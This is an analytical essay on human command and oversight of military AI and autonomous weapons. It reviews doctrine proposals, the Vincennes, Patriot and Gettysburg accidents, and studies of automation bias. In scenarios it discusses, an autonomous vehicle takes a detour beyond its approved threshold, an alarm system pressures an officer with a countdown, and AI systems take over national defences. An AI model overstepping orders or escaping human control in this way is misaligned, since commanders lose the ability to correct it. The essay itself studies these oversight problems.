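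They also speak of the commander's confidence in the vehicle rather than mutual trust, because the vehicle does not trust anyone. The commander expects the vehicle to perform within its limits because the army trained, evaluated and certified it for such missions months earlier. The distinction comes from Robert Bunker, who points out in a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA) that machines have no morals or emotions.

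Bunker thought that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues say that all four apply, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, citing recent advances in AI and their own vignette. The advances are a fair reason to revise Bunker's view, but the vignette isn't, because its writers decided that the vehicle would succeed. They also concede that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so it is hard to know what the certificate in the vignette certifies.

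Even a clear order leaves much unspecified. On a 40-minute journey, a limit of 5 per cent allows a two-minute delay, and the detour exceeds that by 48 seconds. The commander required the vehicle only to notify, not to wait for an answer, so the order, read literally, permitted the detour, although Hepworth and colleagues describe it as unapproved and beyond the vehicle's threshold. The order also did not cover a lost connection, which is likely near a battle. One more sentence would have covered this, such as "If you cannot reach me, carry on as long as the delay stays under 15 per cent."

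Hepworth and colleagues list a thinking adversary as one of three things that set military robots apart from civilian ones. Yet in this scenario the enemy does nothing to the vehicle once it sets off. Felling a tree across a track is an old way of steering traffic into an ambush. If an enemy had felled this tree, the vehicle, acting on its own initiative, would have carried an unconscious soldier towards the trap, and the commander would have approved the route when they were already halfway there.

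### Signing for decisions in advance

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt had already used the phrase for a different idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt starts from tasks that nobody can usefully supervise as they happen. Cyber defence is too fast, a long undersea patrol is too dull to hold anyone's attention, and a swarm does too many things at once.

The remedy comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. With an advance control directive, a commander would decide beforehand what a machine may do when nobody can direct it:

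1. The commander gathers a team of lawyers, engineers and specialists in simulation and military operations. They collect what they know about the machine, the enemy, the weather and the terrain.
2. The team simulates the mission at a speed that suits human thought. It slows a cyberattack down until the commander can consider each decision, and speeds a patrol up until something happens often enough to judge.
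3. The commander makes the decisions in the simulation, including what the machine must not do. The team turns them into options, triggers and limits.
4. The team writes the directive. It covers the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. The team also checks that the machine interprets the orders properly.
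5. The commander signs, and superiors learn enough about the directive to accept responsibility for using the machine.
6. Once out of contact, the machine compares its sensor data with the situations in the directive, carries out the authorised action and keeps a record. The commander reviews the record afterwards, and the team revises the directive.

A commander's signature, like a patient's consent, counts only if the signer knew the relevant facts. Devitt holds that a commander would not be morally responsible for the outcome if staff had supplied partial information to suit an agenda. Whether an informed signature satisfies the law is a separate question.

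Devitt also leaves open whether an autonomous vessel passing near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard should help if doing so would reveal its position. If the planners anticipated this, the directive can contain an answer, such as sending a distress message from 50 kilometres away. Otherwise, the vessel has only its default for situations it can't match to a planned one. Continuing the patrol might leave the people to drown, and going home would abandon the patrol without helping them. Calling headquarters would reveal the vessel's position, and an enemy who learned of that default could stage a shipwreck whenever it wanted to find a vessel.

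The machine in this scheme is limited to its authorised actions and cannot improvise as an officer on the spot could. More planning helps only up to a point, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation produce more than a million combinations. That is too many for a commander to deliberate about, though a computer can simulate them.

The machine must also detect when a situation is new. Devitt imagines software that classifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. It would act on the matching entry in the directive, and the default for strange situations would never apply. Devitt acknowledges that getting software to detect when it is unreliable may be intractable.

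The medical precedent isn't encouraging either. Devitt reports that care directives have some benefits, for example with dementia patients, but also cites a wealth of evidence that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. And in a hospital, doctors and relatives interpret the document at the bedside, whereas the machine has no one to do this. The method seems best suited to narrow jobs where stopping and waiting is often a tolerable default, such as one of Devitt's examples, robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

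### If war outruns human thought

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks commanders will have to decide in advance. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will match people at every cognitive task by 2035 at the latest, and that a version specialised for war may come sooner. These systems would improve themselves during the fighting and make decisions in microseconds across cyberspace, space and swarms of millions of drones. A side that paused to let a person approve or veto an action would lose, so the commander's remaining role would be to state the intent before the war starts.

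For example, a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first. A software agent then reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, a higher-level agent may abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere.

Lacey's inference from fast decisions to a fast war is now easier to doubt than the forecast about AI's abilities. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs most of an hour to cross even the narrowest part of the strait, however quickly software chooses its target. Moving forces between regions takes longer. An admiral could spend five minutes deciding whether to give up the strait while software kept reassigning drones. Lacey's conclusion applies much better to cyber defence than to this decision.

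A defender of his view could reply that the admiral would have time to decide but would not understand the battle well enough, because she would know it only from a summary the software had written, and the battle would have changed before she made up her mind. That is a serious objection to keeping her in charge, though commanders of large human armies have also had to rely on late summaries.

Lacey says people must decide whether to start a war, although machines may defend themselves before a president can respond. He also expects that ground troops will be needed after the first battles, and warns that the systems may prove brittle in situations outside their training. The systems would carry out the commander's intent without moral scruple, so the staff would have to write morality into it.

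Lacey expects the commander's intent to run to tens of thousands of pages, whereas the U.S. Army wants a brief paragraph that soldiers can remember. At two minutes a page, one person would need four months of full-time reading to get through 20,000 pages. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes good command as detailed data flowing up and concise directions flowing down, but here the directions would be long. Such an intent is closer to an advance control directive and has the same weakness, since the machines may do anything the staff forget to forbid. AI would also help to draft the intent and choose which options the staff see.

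Other American proposals also set limits in advance, but do not make setting them the commander's last act. *Synthesized Command & Control* would build intent and constraints into AI systems and apply them continuously, so that control does not depend on occasional human intervention. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls for doctrine that defines the extent and type of human involvement.

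### Learning to command agents

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, agrees that machines will have to act when nobody can reach them, but he wants officers to practise commanding them first. His evidence comes from a hobby project in his basement, where he runs dozens of AI agents, programs that plan and use tools to complete a task. The agents try to find underpriced computer hardware before resellers can buy it. He gives them his intent and lets them work while he is away. He says he learned to write intent for them through failed attempts.

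Nichols holds the commander responsible for what agents do, because calling agents subordinates does not make them answerable. He wants a chain of command in which "no human can hide behind what their agents did."

Nichols would have commanders study an agent's record task by task, because general ability is a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He also wants units to hold their own models, since an enemy can cut the link to a supplier's servers and a contract dispute can end the service before a war starts.

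Agents that share a model can also share its faults. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an order, about ten will misread it, and the rest may notice. If 1,000 copies of one model have a 1 per cent chance of sharing a flaw that makes them misread it, the average number of errors is the same, but usually no copy makes the error and occasionally all of them do. A second copy set to check the first would probably miss the error too. But Nichols points out that once engineers find the flaw, they can correct it in every copy.

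Nichols proposes giving about six officers a unit each for a year, staffed by agents and only ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the software. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, stop short of physical force, and record every model version, order, agent tasking and human intervention. American University's *AI Is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) similarly recommends that officers learn to build agents, and adds stress tests of how an AI-assisted staff performs under attack. Even if the pilot units failed, they would produce better evidence than Nichols's basement setup, which proves little because, as he admits, only he audits it and a failure costs him only money.

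### What each author lets go wrong

Many of these scenarios involve lost communications, but they differ in which link fails. In Visser's strike, the pilots lose contact with headquarters but keep their own sensors, so they know the most and it makes sense for them to decide. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) cuts off the witnesses instead.

In one fictional scenario, Lieutenant Colonel Rostova is on duty at an American headquarters in Europe when software called ARGUS reports hostile drones over the Baltics with 98.7 per cent confidence and recommends shooting. Jamming blocks her call to troops who could check the sky. ARGUS has apparently been right all week. It displays a warning that each minute of delay raises the risk by 42 per cent, and a 60-second countdown begins. The story ends with her cursor over the button. She has the formal authority that Visser wants an officer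 to keep, but no independent way to check the alarm.

| Scenario | Who decides | If contact is lost | How an error would come to light | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visser, missile strike | The pilots, up to launch | The pilots continue within their orders | Crew checks before launch | The pilots, until launch |
| Visser, uncrewed escorts | The mission commander; Ghost Bats choose small manoeuvres | Not described | Confidence indicators and the commander's judgement | The mission commander |
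| Visser, surveillance | The officer in charge recommends; higher command presumably orders the strike | Not described | Track quality, explanations and the officer's review | The officer, by not referring it, or higher command |
| Hepworth and colleagues, evacuation | The commander sets limits; the vehicle chooses how to meet them | The vehicle takes the detour and reports later | Messages, logs and the vehicle's own review | The commander, when in contact |
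| Devitt, advance directive | The commander, beforehand | The machine follows the directive | Simulation before, records after | Nobody during the gap, apart from limits set earlier |
| Lacey, war between AI systems | People start the war and set the intent; agents decide the rest | Agents travelling with the swarms decide | The systems analyse their own results | Higher-level agents |
| Nichols, pilot units | Officers set missions; agents carry them out | Agents continue within the intent | Certification, records and retesting | The commander, when in contact |
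| Wilcox and Metcalf, drone alarm | Rostova, within 60 seconds | She cannot verify the alarm | Troops on the ground, if they answer | Rostova, by refusing |

Small changes to the plots would reverse their lessons. Rostova's story would support human checks if the troops had answered her and reported a flock of birds. A drone strike on an airbase one second after the countdown ended would support Lacey. *Humanity's Last Order* describes a war that the better-prepared side can win. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University publication, tells a story in which an American system takes over the country's defences in May 2030. A Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two systems destroy nearly all advanced technology.

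Michael tried to make the choice of events less arbitrary with a method devised by the planner Peter Schwartz. A planner using it picks the two most important uncertainties and works out a future for each of the four combinations. Michael picked how far the United States would restrain autonomous weapons and how far other countries would, but did not include whether the weapons would work as intended.

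Exercises would leave less of the scenario for its author to decide. Visser recommends practising with broken communications and disrupted information, and setting operators against AI planners to study where their decisions differ. Staff could test the surveillance scenario by adding a false warship to the tracks without telling the officer in charge.

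## What accident investigations show about crews and automated weapons

Derwort argues that people err where machines would not, drawing on a real accident as well as a fictional story about a frigate that sinks by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar to computers for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Derwort infers that fuller use of the automation might have saved the airliner.

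### Seven minutes in the strait

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from two of his superiors. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what Aegis recorded, second by second, with what the crew remembered.

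That morning Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired at Vincennes's helicopter. Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Vincennes's radar picked it up at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran.

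Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but Mode II is military, and the Airbus had no equipment for it. Three minutes into the flight, the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he reported an F-14. His display picked up replies from only one distance at a time, and he had left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather was carrying signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

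One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other gun threw books and equipment off the desks. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait. Then a sailor relaying information about the aircraft began to report that it was losing height. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers turned the firing key, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later.

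| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Falling in the last few miles, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code linked to F-14s |
| Position | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Off the line that airliners usually followed, and turning to attack |
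| Type of aircraft | Nothing, as the radar could not tell | F-14 |

Rogers made the decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior at Central Command, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Crist also noted that Rogers was exercising command by negation, which made him depend even more on what his air adviser told him.

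Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. Two medical experts suggested that the sailor, already convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty thought the sailor might also have confused range with altitude. Errors of memory made the reports harder to explain, since the 7,800 feet that several men remembered was roughly the height of the falling airliner half a minute after the missile struck it.

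A change of track number may also have confused the crew. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then replaced it with 4131 to match another ship's number. Three minutes later a British warship's system used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft about 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Anyone who typed in the old number would then have read the wrong aircraft's speed and height. The tapes show one operator doing this for five seconds. They don't show that he passed anything on, but 448 knots is close to the speed several of the crew remembered.

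The crew's errors also reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, the United States might have kept to that account.

### Measuring an aircraft and identifying it

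Derwort's inference has some support from Fogarty, who concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. Derwort also quotes a contrary statement, that the sensors gave "no clear piece of information" that the aircraft was not an F-14, and objects that they clearly displayed a civil flight. Derwort attributes the statement to the investigating officer, but it comes from Crowe's comments on the report.

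Both overstate the evidence. Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's height and speed, which fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter but did not identify the aircraft. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil transponder modes and followed civil air routes, so neither the transponder code nor the route proved that the aircraft was civilian.

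A rough calculation shows how much knowing the correct altitude could have helped. If an airliner and a fighter had seemed equally likely, and 95 per cent of airliners but only 30 per cent of fighters would be climbing at that point, knowing that the aircraft was climbing would raise the chance that it was an airliner from 50 to 76 per cent. The timetable would have helped more. It listed six airline departures from Bandar Abbas that day, whereas F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. If the odds start at six to one in favour of an airliner instead of even, the same climb raises the chance to 95 per cent. But Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April, so a fighter was more likely during a gunfight than on an ordinary morning, and somebody would have had to decide how much more likely.

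Whether a fully automatic Vincennes would have fired therefore depends on its instructions. A program set to shoot at any "assumed enemy" that ignored warnings and came within ten nautical miles would have destroyed Flight 655, even if it had recorded the climb correctly and never mistaken the airliner for an F-14. A program that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but it would also have spared a fighter attacking from 13,000 feet, which Crowe considered a real possibility. The automatic rule for labelling enemies that day applied only to objects above 55,000 feet flying at more than 1,150 knots, so the software would not have labelled the airliner an enemy. An operator applied the label under a written order that programmers could easily have automated.

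The aircraft's failure to answer warnings would have misled a program too. Vincennes and another ship called it on military and civil distress channels, and the Vincennes crew treated its silence as evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civil channel. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

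The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had similar information and correctly decided that the aircraft was no threat. He had noted its height, the absence of any fighter radar signals and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. Members of his crew had recognised a regular airline flight. His decision was easier, since Sides wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading straight for it. Still, his judgement makes it hard to treat the accident as a case of human versus machine.

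Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats and ended up a mile from the centre line of a civil airway, which better software in the last four minutes would not have changed. Fogarty's technical proposals were more modest than Derwort's. He wanted engineers to consider adding altitude to the large screens the captain watched, and to make the transponder display follow the selected aircraft automatically. Each change would automate a routine task and leave the decision to fire with the captain.

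Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the final report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, since it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and so much else already suggested an attack. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude alone would not have saved the airliner. Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers had already held fire past the point where he had permission to shoot, which suggests he was still undecided, but neither view can be tested.

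### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, some crews made the opposite mistake and accepted a machine's wrong classification. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq might have, and a jet descending to land met them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute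 to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, injuring no one. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, explains how the automation settings contributed to White's death. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a further order. When a track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The officer thought there was still a decision to make before firing, but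 the battery was in automatic mode, in which ready launchers fire without further human input.

These two deaths seem to be a reason for less automation, just as Vincennes seems to be a reason for more. The Patriot radar presumably measured the Tornado's movements well enough. The error came from the rule that classified those movements as a missile's, so with a more accurate radar the system would have applied the same bad rule to better data.

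A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with great success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie passed one Patriot radar, software that mistook only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile would produce 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five.

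The board recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, doubted that this would be enough. Crews spent hours watching a system that seldom required them to act, then had seconds to judge whether it was wrong. Much of their training consisted of drills, which taught them to carry out the system's recommendations faster. Hawley wanted crews with enough experience to know when the software was likely to fail. Later experiments have measured how often people accept bad advice from automated systems, and the Patriot cases show how military training can teach them to accept it.

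### Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s as they came in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile destroyed it, and both survived. Another missile passed within about two aircraft lengths of the second jet. According to Task & Purpose, the cruiser's crew also tracked another friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

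This time both the equipment and the crew failed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details the Navy's investigation. The system that reads transponders was malfunctioning, and the people on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar. Investigators traced some of the transponder trouble to Aegis software on other ships as well. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

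Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the transponder system had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done essentially nothing about it. People need to know about such failures to calibrate their trust in the equipment. An officer who thinks a broken system works will take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, when it is not evidence of anything.

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), puts more weight on people. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its crew had not helped plan the air strike the jets were returning from, and they ignored or did not hear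 calls to cease fire.

As with Vincennes, someone nearby had more accurate information. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group saw the aircraft marked as friendly. According to The Washington Times (2025), investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the cruiser's crew that the aircraft were friendly.

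Fogarty had found no negligence on Vincennes and thought that Rogers acted prudently on the information available to him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against everything he could have known, including faults he could have discovered and training he could have demanded, and found it wrong. Rogers would fare much worse under the same test, since the correct altitude was on a console beside him.

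Full automation might not have saved the jets, because Aegis would have had to decide whether to fire using the same faulty transponder readings and patchy data link. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting while a person continues to decide. On both cruisers a person made the decision, but the mistake came earlier, when the crew misidentified the aircraft. Leaving the final decision to a person may add very little protection if that person is given an inaccurate picture of the situation.

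### The accidents that never happened

Investigators can establish how a known accident came about, especially when they have recordings, but gaps remain. Fogarty's team could not recover what Rogers or his air adviser had called up on their displays, so the report relies on the two men's testimony for what they looked at in the last minute. Iran did not provide the airliner's flight recorder. Readers of the report also know that the aircraft was an airliner, so the officer who called out "possible commercial" stands out far more to them than he could have in a noisy room full of other reports.

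Accident reports are a much poorer guide to whether automation makes accidents rarer. Suppose that software alone would shoot down ten friendly aircraft in a given number of encounters. A crew supervising it catches eight of those errors but adds three of its own, so five aircraft are lost. Investigators study those five losses and blame people for three. Removing the crew would double the losses to ten, but a reader of the reports might conclude that it would prevent most of them. With other numbers, the crew would cause more losses than it prevented, but the five reports could look the same.

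The missing evidence consists of errors that someone caught, though a few of these are recorded by chance. On 8 June 1988 another American warship, USS Halyburton, ordered a British Airways flight to turn as it approached Dubai. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another airliner. The incident appears in Fogarty's report because air traffic controllers in Dubai lodged a formal protest, and there might be no record of it if no other aircraft had been nearby.

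Investigations of wrongful shootings also leave out the harm that holding fire can cause. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. American commanders then revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and Fogarty listed Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. A navy that adjusted its software in response to only one of these incidents would make it slower to fire if that incident was Vincennes and quicker if it was Stark.

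Even the Patriot figures do not provide a reliable rate. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and nobody knows how often crews rejected a false alarm. Armed forces could collect some of this evidence by keeping recordings of every alarm that ended without a shot, along with what the software recommended and what the crew did. The third aircraft in the Gettysburg case would be a good place to start, because the same crew held its fire while using the same faulty equipment.

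## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

Experiments can fill part of the gap that accident reports leave, because a researcher who knows the right answer in every case can record the bad advice people refused as well as the bad advice they followed. Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, so they show only indirectly whether commanders can match their trust to a machine's reliability.

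### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The cadets, 45 per cent of the 529 invited from a compulsory international relations course, did the task in May 2025. The civilians had done the same task in 2022. They lived in nine countries, had attended university and were no older than 25.

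Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In all but about one round in nine, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

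| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 23% | 14% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice, with results adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and stated trust in it. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

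Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and equally so. Their counting method makes this conclusion much weaker. About half of the advice was correct, so a participant who ignored all of it would have scored zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for aversion. The aversion count also seems to include rounds in which the participant was right from the start and the AI agreed, so there was no answer to change.

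A rough estimate for the cadets is quite different. About 258 of their 516 rounds had correct advice, and they switched in about 29 of those. If their first answers were right about three times in four, as in practice, only about 65 of the 258 rounds contained a mistake that the advice could have corrected, so they would have accepted nearly half of the corrections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. They also cite Vincennes as a case of aversion because, they say, Aegis had identified Flight 655 as an airliner, but Aegis had only measured its height and speed.

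The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 per cent). These figures come from a separate comparison, which gives lower switching rates overall. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person made almost no difference. The young civilians responded to neither description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, since it is usually better than an untested one. In this experiment, however, the advice was wrong half the time under either label, so the cadets were responding to the label rather than to any difference in reliability.

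### What military training may have changed

West Point gives all its cadets basic military training and teaches them something about AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, and were both more excited by it and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed.

Being a cadet predicted who followed bad advice, but knowledge of AI and stated trust in AI did not. Military training may explain this, but so may other differences between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets all attended an American academy that selects its students, and they did the task three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Testing the same cadets before and after a course would be a good first test of whether it did.

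The civilians came from an earlier and larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024). It gave the task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers on an AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

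The curve is less reliable than it seems. It measures how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right, so a rate of 25 per cent isn't necessarily too high. Its top end is also based on few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31. A result about people who had done badly in practice is more persuasive. Those among them with more background in AI used its advice better, and the share of their switches that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

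The West Point results fit the curve only loosely. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along it than the civilians, past the stage of overconfidence. The raw averages, which peak at a score of roughly 0.2, support this placement. But the equation that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to their data peaks at about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the score. By that equation, the cadets should have been among the easiest people to sway, yet they were harder to sway than the civilians. The 2026 analysis also tested for a straight-line effect of AI background, which could miss a rise followed by a fall. The newer study therefore shows that the cadets resisted bad advice unusually well, but it doesn't show that knowledge of AI was the reason.

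### What officers say they trust

Higher-ranking officers have answered surveys about AI, but nobody in these surveys had to act on its advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology using AI in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust.

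The table gives the effects on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.25 equals one point on the officers' scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Fully autonomous | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 to +0.10 |
| Used to collect intelligence | Used for strikes | +0.07 |
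| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| Used on the ground or in space | Used in the air | No clear effect |
| Adopted by other countries, including China or Russia | Adopted by Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, lowering it by about 1.25 points. Maximum precision raised it by less than half a point, and one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers' average trust was almost the same under American and international regulation, so they may have cared mainly that somebody was regulating the technology.

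Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war or how to end one, but the scenarios described technologies that carry out strikes, gather intelligence or protect troops. Lushenko thinks the attitudes extend to higher levels of command, but suggests that researchers who doubt this could rewrite the scenarios around deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the results are better evidence of what officers want from equipment than of whether they would take a machine's advice on strategy.

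Another survey by Lushenko at the same colleges specified the level of decision. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in a comparison group when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower when people oversaw those decisions. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, the officers supported adopting the technology more than they trusted it, perhaps because they expected to need it anyway.

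*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes a survey of nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities, who trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. These answers may not conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, which showed in what they did with advice. How the university cadets would act on advice is unknown, and among the people Kahn and colleagues tested, stated trust did not predict who would follow a bad recommendation.

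Two experiments that measured behaviour found people much easier to sway. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets had an adviser for three months of exercises in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49 per cent of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48 per cent of those with a human one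 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

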